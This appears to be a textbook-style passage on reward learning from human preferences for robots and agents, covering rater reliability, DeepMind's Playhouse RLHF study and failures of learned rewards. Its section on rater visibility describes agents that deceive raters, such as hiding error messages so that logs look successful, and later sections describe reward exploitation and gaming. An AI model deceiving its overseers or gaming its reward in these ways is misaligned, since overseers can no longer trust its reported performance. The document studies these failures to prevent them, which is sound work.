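Pref-GUIDE's voting version is meant to reduce the influence of unreliable evaluators. It first trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 evaluators. For every pair of samples, each model votes 1 if it scores the first higher, 0 if it scores the second higher, and 0.5 if it scores them about equally. The average vote becomes the pair's new label. If 30 models score the first sample higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 score them about equally, the label is (30 + 5)/50, or 0.7. A final reward model is trained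 on these labels. The votes come from models of the evaluators, not from the evaluators themselves, 49 of whom never saw the moment in question.

After the human feedback ended, the agents continued training on the learned rewards for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 people and for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests. The individual models beat GUIDE in all three games with the top 15, but fell slightly below it in the treasure hunt with all 50. Voting gave the best results with both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a detailed reward that experts had designed. Training one model on everyone's pooled data worked better in bowling but worse in the two harder games.

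Averaging is reasonable in all three games because each has a fixed goal. In a home, a label of 0.7 might mean that 15 people consistently wanted something else.

### When raters can't see enough

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's choices to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. Raters preferred this, so training reinforced it. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have had the same misleading view.

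Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention this case and analyse the general problem. They assume that a rater sees an observation $o$ of a recording $s$, considers what might really have happened, and judges the average. If $G(s')$ is the true total reward of a possible recording $s'$, and $B(s'\mid o)$ is the probability that the rater assigns to it, then the reward model learns

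$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

This is how good the recording looks, and the policy learns to maximise it.

Their main example involves software, but the arithmetic would be the same for a robot. An agent installs one program, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install another. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure brings the total to −5 because people dislike concealment. Raters see only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent stops after the first program. The rater considers both equally likely and so values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the second installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

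| What the agent does | True average | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the first program | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the rater's choices selects the agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent looks better to raters than the best policy does, and that they overestimate its performance more.

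Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent ought to stop, for a total of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so the agent learns to avoid suspicion by attempting an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent accepts a worse result so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

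They also tested a correction that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. It did not in the case in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no method can infer from the rater's choices how much each kind of success is worth. Raters would need a better view to supply that information, however many labels they gave. For the robot hand, a side camera would have been enough.

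### Judging the outcome or the decision

The Bradley-Terry formula compares summed rewards, so it assumes that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Even raters who see everything may not judge this way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available.

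Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to someone four steps away. Each step costs 1 point, delivering the cup earns 20, and picking up a stray sock earns 1. The best possible total from here is 16. A rater sees two clips of three steps each:

- In the direct clip, the robot walks towards the person. It collects −3 and ends one step away, with 19 points still available.
- In the sock clip, it walks the other way and picks up a sock after one step. It collects −2 and ends seven steps away, with 13 points still available.

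When each action has only one possible result, regret is the best total reward available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward collected in the clip and the best total still available at its end. For the direct clip that is 16 − (−3 + 19) = 0, and for the sock clip it is 16 − (−2 + 13) = 5. A rater who judges by reward collected would choose the sock clip 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret would choose the direct clip more than 99% of the time.

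Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than reward collected did, and led to better learned rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by reward collected. In the cup example, the software could fit the choices by scoring each direct step 0 and the steps of the detour −1, −2 and −2. Those scores measure how good each decision was and don't include the 20 points for delivering the cup.

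Judging by regret also requires the rater to know what the robot could have done. A rater who doesn't know about a shorter route can't penalise the robot for not taking it.

### Changing how people compare

Developers usually respond to such a mismatch by changing the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried changing people's answers instead. Participants learned how points were scored in a simple game about moving a delivery vehicle across a grid, then compared pairs of paths. The researchers had set the scoring, so they could calculate the reward collected and the regret for every path.

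The study tested several ways of getting people to judge paths by one standard or the other. Some participants saw the relevant number beside each path but were not told to use it. Others learned to calculate it, and some of these then judged paths in a different game. For another group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". The table compares each group with people who received none of these interventions.

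| Change | People per group | Towards reward collected | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train, then judge the same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train, then judge another game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | No reliable shift |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out. Those participants did report more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also already judging largely by regret, which left less room for change.

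Wording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to direct attention to expected results, but the only statistically reliable shift was towards regret. These smaller experiments need repeating because they had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests also compared individual labels, and each person gave dozens, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results considerably.

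The changes mostly improved the learned rewards, but training people to count reward collected made those rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of judging by reward collected: quite different reward functions can explain the same choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this changes how people express their preferences but not their underlying rewards. That is convincing for the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same points and nobody's own wishes were at stake. It is less convincing for the woman in the armchair, who has been given no points to learn. If the question directs her to immediate outcomes, she may ignore that the robot has parked where she can't get past it. Her answer would be accurate, but by choosing that question the developers would have decided that her being able to leave the chair doesn't count.

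An interface arguably improves measurement when it helps people apply an aim they already have, and changes their preference when it supplies the aim. Developers can check which has happened by training one agent on answers to the neutral question and another on answers to the revised one, then asking the same people which agent they would rather have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not run this test, and instead measured success against the points they had taught.

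### Agreement through better instructions

Instructions matter even when the raters are highly paid experts. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to label *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for models that judge answers about images. Three experts judged each item. For general questions, they marked each of two answers as correct or incorrect, then chose the better one or called a tie.

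In pilot rounds, some experts objected to details that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions, telling experts to concentrate on major errors and to count serious omissions as well. The share of correctness judgements on which all three experts agreed rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons on which they agreed rose from 63% to 75%.

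If every item had a right answer and the experts erred independently and equally often, the rise in unanimous judgements would mean that each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%. But the new instructions also narrowed the question, so some of the extra agreement probably came from telling people to leave out matters on which they differed. That suits a test of factual correctness. Telling raters to ignore a robot's speed unless it hits something would also raise agreement, but the ratings would then leave out a nervous user's concern about speed.

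### A pilot before the main collection

A small pilot can expose many of these problems before a project pays for thousands of labels. Ten raters and 40 pairs of clips are enough to start. Each rater should see ten of the pairs again later in the session, with left and right swapped and no warning that they are repeats.

The form should offer "cannot tell" separately from "equally good", because raters often choose "cannot tell" when the problem is the clip rather than the behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers from their data, which is sensible for fitting a reward, but developers should count them during a pilot. If the answers cluster around one camera position or one kind of clip, the developers know what to fix.

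After raters have judged pairs from the usual camera, they should judge the same pairs again with views from the side and from above. Developers can then compare how often answers changed with how often they change when raters simply repeat the task with the usual camera. A much higher rate with the added views means that the usual camera hides something important.

Finally, the developers should compare how often raters repeat their own answers with how often they agree with each other. If raters share a goal and each independently makes mistakes 10% of the time, both figures will be 82%. When both are low, clearer clips or instructions may help. If raters repeat their own answers 82% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, the developers should ask a few of them to explain their choices, because repeating questions alone, as in *RobotEQ 3.0*, doesn't distinguish different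 preferences from consistent misreadings. Raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come well after the originals.

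## Fitting the reward and training the agent: DeepMind's Playhouse experiment

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had to settle all of these questions for its 2022 study, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The team gathered about five million human judgements of behaviour in a simulated house, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to improve an agent that could talk, move around and handle objects. The agent was small by today's standards, with 71 million parameters, but the paper covers the whole procedure, from the raters' written rules to live tests, so I use it here as a worked example.

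### A house with two players

The Playhouse is a simulated house that DeepMind still uses to test newer agents such as SIMA 2. Every episode has a new arrangement of rooms, furniture, toys and household objects. Two players control robot avatars. The setter types instructions or questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. In many episodes the setter saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around the house, and turned it into a specific request. The team used prompts because people might otherwise have kept repeating a few favourite requests.

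The players were contractors. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the experiment, the team recruited them through Google's internal labelling platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate. It seated them in two groups and paired people across the groups at random, without telling them who their partner was. Each pair swapped roles every 30 minutes, and the pairs changed every hour. The later papers don't give these details, but the team probably kept recruiting the same way. Nothing suggests that the team chose the players because they might one day use such an agent.

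### Imitation before judgement

The team began with behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded human actions. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) recorded about 310,000 five-minute episodes of two people playing together, which comes to nearly three years of play. An optimiser then adjusted the policy $\pi$ to make the human solver's actions as probable as possible, given everything the solver had seen and read so far. It did this by minimising

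$$\text{loss}=-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\mid o_0,\dots,o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the human's action at step $t$. In live tests the resulting agent succeeded more than 70% of the time, which was about three quarters of the human rate.

Starting with imitation saves raters a great deal of time. An untrained agent in the Playhouse almost never does what anyone asks, so raters would judge nearly every attempt a failure. Human solvers took 28 seconds per task on average in the 2020 data. At that pace, if the agent succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a rater would typically watch for nearly eight hours before seeing a success. Christiano and colleagues could start from random movement because their raters compared clips of much simpler tasks, where one clip was often slightly better than the other.

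The cloning loss gives every action the same weight, however much depends on it, a weakness of imitation that human judgement can correct. Solvers spent 69% of their time idle, so a policy can predict human actions well on average and still fail to grasp a cup at the right moment. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the probability an agent assigned to human actions had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with its success in live tests.

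### Marking moments

To collect behaviour for raters to judge, the team had people play the setter while the imitation agent played the solver. In some episodes a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Those recordings often show a mistake followed directly by its correction. The team also added recordings of two people playing together, which mostly show good behaviour.

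Raters judged moments within a single episode, which share a house and a conversation. Comparing separate episodes would have been awkward, because the solver might have fetched a pear from the pantry in one and counted candles in a different house in another. The team could have rebuilt the same house and had the setter repeat the request, but two long conversations diverge even when they start identically. With a physical robot, someone would also have to put every object back.

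A rater moved back and forth through the recording, watching from the solver's viewpoint, and clicked wherever the solver had made progress or suffered a setback. In 2020, the team had let raters draw a curve of the solver's performance over time. Drawing took too long and the curves were inconsistent between raters, so the team asked only whether the solver had succeeded and when. The 2022 marks contain more detail than those judgements but are still quick to make. Raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

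The written rules asked for a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to doing so. A negative mark was for a clear mistake or for anything irrelevant to the instruction. For the request "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the rules listed these examples:

- Raters should mark it as positive when the solver picks up the orange duck, enters the bedroom, or places the duck on the shelf.
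- Raters should mark it as negative when the solver picks up something else, wanders into another room, puts the duck in the wrong place, says something irrelevant, or knocks over other objects.

If the instruction involved dialogue, raters also marked everything the solver said. A wrong answer got a negative mark, while a sensible question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, got a positive one.

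These rules build the team's own standard into the reward. A solver that doesn't know where the duck is may have good reason to look in the pantry first, but under the rules this counts as wandering. The rules don't cover how fast the solver moves or how close it comes to the other player. A rater who disliked an avatar rushing at people could have called it a clear mistake, but had no instruction to look for it.

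The rater also had to guess what the setter meant. In an example from the 2020 data, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard beside the table. The episode counted as a success because the keyboard fit the description, though only the setter could have said whether it was the object they wanted.

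### Fitting a score to the marks

The reward model uses all the images and dialogue up to each moment $t$ to calculate a utility $U(t)$, a score for how well the episode has gone so far. The team called its training method the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments in the same recording. $U_1$ is the utility at the earlier moment, $U_2$ is the utility at the later one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The marks between the two moments determine the loss.

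| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln\sigma(U_2-U_1)$ | Raises the later moment above the earlier one |
| Only negative | $-\ln\sigma(U_1-U_2)$ | Lowers the later moment below the earlier one |
| None | $C\,(U_2-U_1)^2$ | Keeps the two moments level |
| Both kinds | No loss | None |

The constant $C$ sets how strongly the training holds the utility level when nobody has marked anything.

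Suppose a solver picks up the duck 20 seconds into an episode, drops it at 30 seconds and picks it up again at 40. The rater marks these events as positive, negative and positive. Second 25 should then score higher than both second 15 and second 35. Seconds 21 and 29 should score about the same, because nothing happened between them.

A positive and a negative mark both fall between seconds 15 and 35, so the training skips that pair. This is sensible, because the rater never said whether the drop lost more progress than the pick-up had gained. But it means the labels don't show how a duck on the floor before the pick-up compares with a duck on the floor after the drop.

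The method also ignores how many marks of one kind lie between two moments, so one positive mark gives the same loss as five. Entering the bedroom and finishing the whole job each get one mark, so a rater can't record that finishing matters more.

The reward model had the same structure as the agent and started from the imitation agent's trained weights, so it began with some ability to recognise objects and understand requests. While it learned from the marks, it also kept training to predict human actions and to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode.

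The team also made artificial examples of bad behaviour. For about a third of the episodes, software replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode. A solver carrying a duck to a shelf may look competent, but it is doing the wrong thing if the instruction is to count the candles. Such examples should make the model less likely to reward purposeful movement that is unrelated to the request. No rater checked them, and an occasional swapped instruction may have fitted the behaviour by chance.

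To test whether the finished model had learned to judge answers, the team took one recorded question and replaced the solver's correct reply with wrong ones. The model gave correct answers positive rewards and wrong answers negative ones, with a smaller penalty for a plausible wrong answer than for an incoherent one.

### Rewarding changes in utility

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

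$$r_t=U(t+1)-U(t)$$

These changes add up over an episode to the final utility minus the initial utility, so without a discount for delay, the agent gains only if it ends in a better position than it started in.

Suppose that picking up the duck raises $U$ by 0.8 and dropping it lowers $U$ by 0.8. An agent that picks it up and holds it earns 0.8. An agent that keeps picking it up and dropping it earns 0.8, then −0.8, then 0.8 again. The team also discounted delayed rewards, multiplying them by 0.96 for each step of delay. With ten steps between events, each event therefore counts for $0.96^{10}$, or 0.66, of the one before, and endless repetition is worth

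$$0.8\,(1-0.66+0.66^2-\dots)=\frac{0.8}{1+0.66}\approx 0.48$$

Holding the duck is worth more than repeatedly dropping it and picking it up, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to keep dropping it. If the agent earned 0.8 for every pick-up and lost nothing for a drop, repeating the cycle would be worth 1.43, and an agent that maximised its reward would never put the duck on the shelf.

This protection assumes that $U$ returns to its old value after each drop, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The model scores the whole history, so it can score an untouched duck differently from one that the solver has picked up and dropped. The labels don't correct this, because training skips intervals with both kinds of mark. If each drop lowered $U$ by only 0.3, endless repetition would be worth 1.08, more than holding the duck. With these numbers, repetition is worthwhile for the agent if each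 drop lowers $U$ by less than about 0.53.

The team did not report any agent doing this, and continued imitation training would discourage it, since people asked to put a duck on a shelf don't juggle ducks. But a rising modelled reward can't rule it out. This reward rose steadily during training and was similar on new episodes and ones the agent had trained on, which shows that the agent had not memorised particular houses or requests. The same reward model produced both sets of scores, so the comparison doesn't test the model, and the team needed separate tests with people.

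### Practising with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning takes far too many attempts for a person to take part in each one, so the team reused recordings of human setters. Software restored the house to its state at the start of a recording and replayed the setter's movements and messages step by step, while the agent acted freely as solver. The reward model scored the result.

Because the setter is a recording, an agent that asks which ball the setter means gets no answer, unless the original solver happened to ask the same thing at the same time. The raters' rules reward such questions, but training gives the agent no chance to learn how to use the reply. The agent also practises only on requests that somebody has already made.

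The team tried replacing the recordings with a second agent that had learned to give instructions by imitating human setters. Solvers trained with this artificial setter did as well in live tests as those trained on replays. They also did as well on a set of easier requests but worse on a set of difficult ones, perhaps because the artificial setter made fewer difficult requests.

Throughout this stage, the agent continued to learn from recordings of people as well as from the reward. For movement, the imitation loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss had a weight of 0.5. For speech, the weights were 5 and 0.1. These ratios don't measure influence exactly because the losses naturally differ in size, but the team relied much more on imitation for speech than for movement.

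### Results by test

The team compared the finished agent with the imitation agent in three ways, and each left the verdict to somebody else.

| Test | Who decides on success | Result with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six scripted tasks | A program | Better than imitation on all six |
| 162 recorded scenarios | Raters watching videos | Clearly better than imitation |
| Live interaction | The setter who made the request | 89% success, higher than imitation |

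Among the scripted tasks, the clearest improvement was in putting one object next to another. The imitation agent had stopped improving at this after about 700,000 training updates, and further imitation alone did not help. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate.

The 162 scenarios came from episodes in which the team had asked setters to challenge the agent. Software replays the start of each episode, then the agent takes over. Each agent made ten attempts at each scenario, and raters judged every attempt from video. An earlier version of this test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with live results, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks. It also took less than a sixth of the human time of live testing.

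The agent trained on scripted rewards struggled on these scenarios. People had asked for things like a tower of tissue rolls or a triangle of books, which no scripted reward covered.

Some requests also had no clear standard for success. "Stand far from me" doesn't specify a distance, so the rater had to choose one. A request to eat two fruits from the pantry was harder to judge because the avatar can't eat. The score includes the raters' decisions in these cases.

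In the live test, a person played setter for five minutes and judged each request as a success or a failure. The agent succeeded 89% of the time. This is reported as 92% of the human level in one part of the paper and 93% in another, which implies a human success rate of about 96% or 97%. The agent also finished sooner than the imitation agent, especially on physical tasks.

I give this test the most weight because the person judging the agent had made the request and knew what it meant. But *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters tend to give easier instructions to less capable agents. If that happened here, the real difference between the two agents was larger than the difference in their success rates. The same person's scores can also vary from one session to the next. In the team's earlier tests, setters were cooperative and did not look for failures, so a live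 success rate from such a test is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with someone trying to make it fail.

The 71-million-parameter agent with the learned reward beat a 165-million-parameter imitation agent on both the scripted tasks and the scenarios, so making the imitation agent bigger did not match the gain from the learned reward. The learned reward helped at every model size the team tried, from 5 million parameters upwards.

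### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried the more obvious approach of predicting the marks themselves. At each step, an autoregressive model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the ones before it, estimated the probability that a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. While the agent trained, software picked one of these three outcomes at random according to those probabilities and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively.

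Agents trained this way did better than the imitation agent but clearly worse than those trained on changes in utility. The team called these experiments preliminary and did not isolate the cause. Random draws make the reward noisier, which could be enough to explain the difference. But the direct method also has no running score, so if the model predicts a positive mark for each pick-up and misses some of the drops, the agent can gain reward by repeating the two, as in the example above. I think this is a good argument for rewarding changes in a single score, though nobody has tested it on these agents.

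### Two rounds of tower building

In the main experiment, the team trained the reward model and then trained the agent on it. A smaller experiment went through this cycle twice. The team collected 55,000 episodes in which setters asked the imitation agent to build various kinds of towers, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. That agent then played 66,000 more episodes, and the team used the marks from both rounds to train a second reward model and a second agent.

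Each round produced a better tower builder, and by the second round the agent scored higher than people did. But the human score is a modest standard. On the earlier version of the scenario test, contractors averaged about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. In 25 of the 100 failed attempts the team reviewed, the player hadn't tried to do the task. The tower result probably means the agent beat an average contractor using a mouse and keyboard.

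The second round matters because an agent that has learned to stack four objects makes mistakes that the imitation agent never got far enough to make, and raters need to see those too. Christiano and colleagues kept returning to their raters for the same reason. But each repetition takes a lot of data. The second round used 66,000 more episodes for one kind of task, in a house where people asked for hundreds of different things. The team left open how much new data each round needs.

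### Short-sighted marks

Raters find it easiest to judge what is happening in the moment. The team warned that this can make an agent short-sighted. The agent may avoid an action that raters often mark as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose the setter asks for the duck in a box that a large ball already fills, so the solver has to take the ball out first. The raters' rules list picking up the wrong object as a negative event, so a rater who follows the examples closely will mark this as a mistake. Say that $U$ falls by 0.5 when the solver lifts the ball and rises by 1.3 when the duck goes in. $U$ rises by 0.8 overall, but the discount shrinks the later gain. If the duck goes in 24 or more steps after the ball comes out, the discounted gain is smaller than the 0.5 loss, and the agent does better by standing still.

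The 2021 agent received a new observation 3.75 times a second. If the 2022 agent did the same and the discount applied to each observation, 24 steps would last about six seconds. Many household jobs involve longer detours. Better marks would solve only part of this problem, because a discount of 0.96 also makes the agent undervalue distant successes, even correctly marked ones. Imitation training works against both effects because the recordings include people taking the ball out.

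Raters could judge longer stretches instead, as the team suggests, but each judgement would then cover more behaviour and there would be fewer judgements to learn from. It would be easier to rewrite the rule so that raters give a positive mark for moving an obstacle out of the way, but developers would have to think of each similar case in advance.

### Smaller gains in speech

The learned reward improved physical tasks much more than spoken ones. The team suggested borrowing methods from chatbot research, but two features of the experiment may explain the gap. Training gave the reward little weight for speech, and the recorded setter never answered a question, so the agent couldn't practise a real exchange.

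The way people judge answers may also contribute. In the earlier scenario test, an imitation agent with no vision did reasonably well on questions, though it failed at almost every physical instruction. Many questions have few possible answers, so it could guess. Raters give a correct "yes" a positive mark whether the agent looked or guessed. Agents rarely complete physical tasks by luck, so marks on those tasks are better evidence of what an agent can do.

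### One rater per episode

The study collected a very large number of marks, but each episode had only 1.2 raters on average. If every episode had at least one rater, no more than about one in five had a second. Six people marked one of the episodes shown in the paper, but that was rare.

One rater might accept the row of potted plants lying on their sides, and another might reject it. If both mark the same episode, their disagreement is easy to see. If they mark similar episodes in different houses, the data contain one positive and one negative mark, and the difference could come from the furniture or the wording of the request just as well as from the raters.

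The reward model then averages them. If 100 raters marked moments like this one, 69 as positive and 31 as negative, the best-fitting rise in $U$ would be about 0.8. Now suppose all 100 would call the moment progress, but 16 miss it and leave no mark. If $C$ is 1, a value I chose for illustration, the best-fitting rise is again about 0.8. So the agent receives the same reward whether some raters disagree or some miss the moment.

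In the 2020 paper, the team had several raters judge some of the episodes as successes or failures, which gives some evidence of how often people disagreed. For human players, individual verdicts matched the majority about 88% of the time for one role and 92% for the other. (The text and the table assign the two figures to opposite roles.) Each rater's own verdict counts towards the majority, which raises these figures. Three people tossing coins would match their majority 75% of the time. The team recognised that raters might disagree because a word such as "near" is ambiguous or because someone misread the instruction, but did not try to separate the two causes.

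The later scenario test checked raters' accuracy using software that mixed in reference episodes for which the team had its own correct labels. Raters scored close to 90% on these. Like Yuan and colleagues' filter, this check can catch carelessness, but it also marks raters wrong for applying a different, reasonable standard.

The team could have measured disagreement among raters with about 6% more viewings. Its average implies about 440,000 viewings of episodes, and having six people instead of one mark 5,000 of those episodes would have added 25,000. With an identifier for each rater, the team could then have checked whether the same people kept objecting to the same things. It could also have asked some setters to mark their own episodes, to learn how often an outside rater approved of something the setter hadn't wanted.

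## Finding errors in the learned reward

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which are rater comparisons left out of fitting. A model that predicts 97% of these labels correctly can still be wrong about behaviour that arises in policy training, because the held-out labels cover the same pool of behaviour as the labels used for fitting. Policy training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour no rater has seen. If the model gives high scores to behaviour that raters would reject, the policy can learn that behaviour, which is called reward exploitation.

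Suppose 1% of a robot's possible behaviours exploit the reward model, which scores them above all others. Someone who audits 50 behaviours at random finds none of these exploits with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61. Held-out accuracy hardly changes either, because only about 2% of random pairs include an exploit. But an optimiser that generates 256 candidates and keeps the top scorer picks an exploit 92% of the time. An auditor can also rank behaviours by score. About ten of every 1,000 recordings will show an exploit, and watching the 50 with the highest scores would reveal them all.

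In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) produced this failure with a simulated robot arm. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips of the arm trying to open a drawer, and the resulting reward model predicted 97% of held-out choices. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer in all ten runs. When a planner searched hard for actions with high learned reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In a recorded run, the arm made its pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle.

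### False cues

A reward model can fit its labels by using a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to a known problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for false cues in learned rewards under favourable conditions. A scripted labeller compared 52,326 pairs of simulated recordings without error, and the reward model's inputs included everything the labels depended on. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

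| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a jointed arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the good one. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore correctly optimized the reward it was given, and the error was in the reward.

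In most feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon from front to back relative to the person's head, which brings it closer to the mouth only while it is in front of the face. Suppose the score is minus the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A spoon 30 cm in front correctly scores lower (−30) than one at the lips (0), but a spoon 20 cm past the mouth scores higher than both (20). The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

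The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings. Removing inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds, improved reaching drastically. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs.

Increasing the number of labeled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate for feeding from 6% to 60%, but the rate for scratching never got above about 1%. A proper scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the model didn't learn that combination until the researchers gave it a ready-made signal for "scratched".

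Missing inputs can do even more damage. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, the robot's success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model needed this information to interpret the labels correctly, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

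### Stale labels

A label goes stale when the policy no longer behaves like either of the clips the rater compared. The rater's judgement of those clips is still correct, but it is of little use for evaluating what the robot does now. In a 2017 experiment with Pong, the agent learned to play very long rallies because all the labels dated from the start of training.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly on nine Atari games. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept receiving labels, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their learned reward rose dramatically while their game score collapsed. The researchers found persistent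 exploitation only when the reward model received no new labels. With fresh labels, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

Preference labels can be out of date as soon as they are collected if software chooses clips of behavior the agent has already abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues tracked where an agent went as it learned to cross a flat space to a goal in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Common methods for choosing "informative" pairs often picked clips from places the agent no longer visited. The researchers instead drew pairs at random from a small set of the agent's latest recordings. Combined with two other changes to training, this approach beat two established methods on six walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks. On locomotion tasks,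 performance declined when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the agent's whole history instead.

All of those labels came from a scripted labeller, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people find recent clips harder to compare. But the results help explain why choosing pairs on which reward models disagree often works little better than choosing at random. Yuan and colleagues did get gains from such pairs, but they trained on fixed recordings, where there was no new behaviour to label.

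### Too much optimisation

The learned reward is imperfect even with fresh labels and no obvious false cue, and its errors matter more the harder it is optimised. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in language models in 2023: optimising harder against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a better reward model.

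Bakshi and Bose measured the same effect in robot control by varying how hard a planner searches. At each step, the planner simulates 256 slightly different versions of the copied policy's next actions. The reward model scores each version, the planner averages the versions using weights based on those scores, and the robot executes the first action of the average. Gentle search spreads the weight widely, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the highest-scoring versions. The table gives the true reward earned. The labels for running and hopping came from Yuan and colleagues' crowd.

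| Task and labels | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 scripted labels | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted labels | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. The last column shows that the learned reward is usually the cause, because hard search works well with the true reward. In hopping, though, harder search also did worse with the true reward, so part of that loss comes from the planner.

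A short formula explains why hard search is risky. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the model's errors across the $N$ plans, and let $w_i$ be the weight on plan $i$ relative to equal weighting. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{predicted gain}-\sigma s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

where both gains compare the weighted plans with the average plan. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans makes $s$ about 16, while spreading it evenly over the best half makes $s$ equal to 1. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The top plan scores about 2.8 above average, so the formula guarantees only 2.8 − 8, or −5.2. The top half scores 0.8 above average, which guarantees a gain of 0.3.

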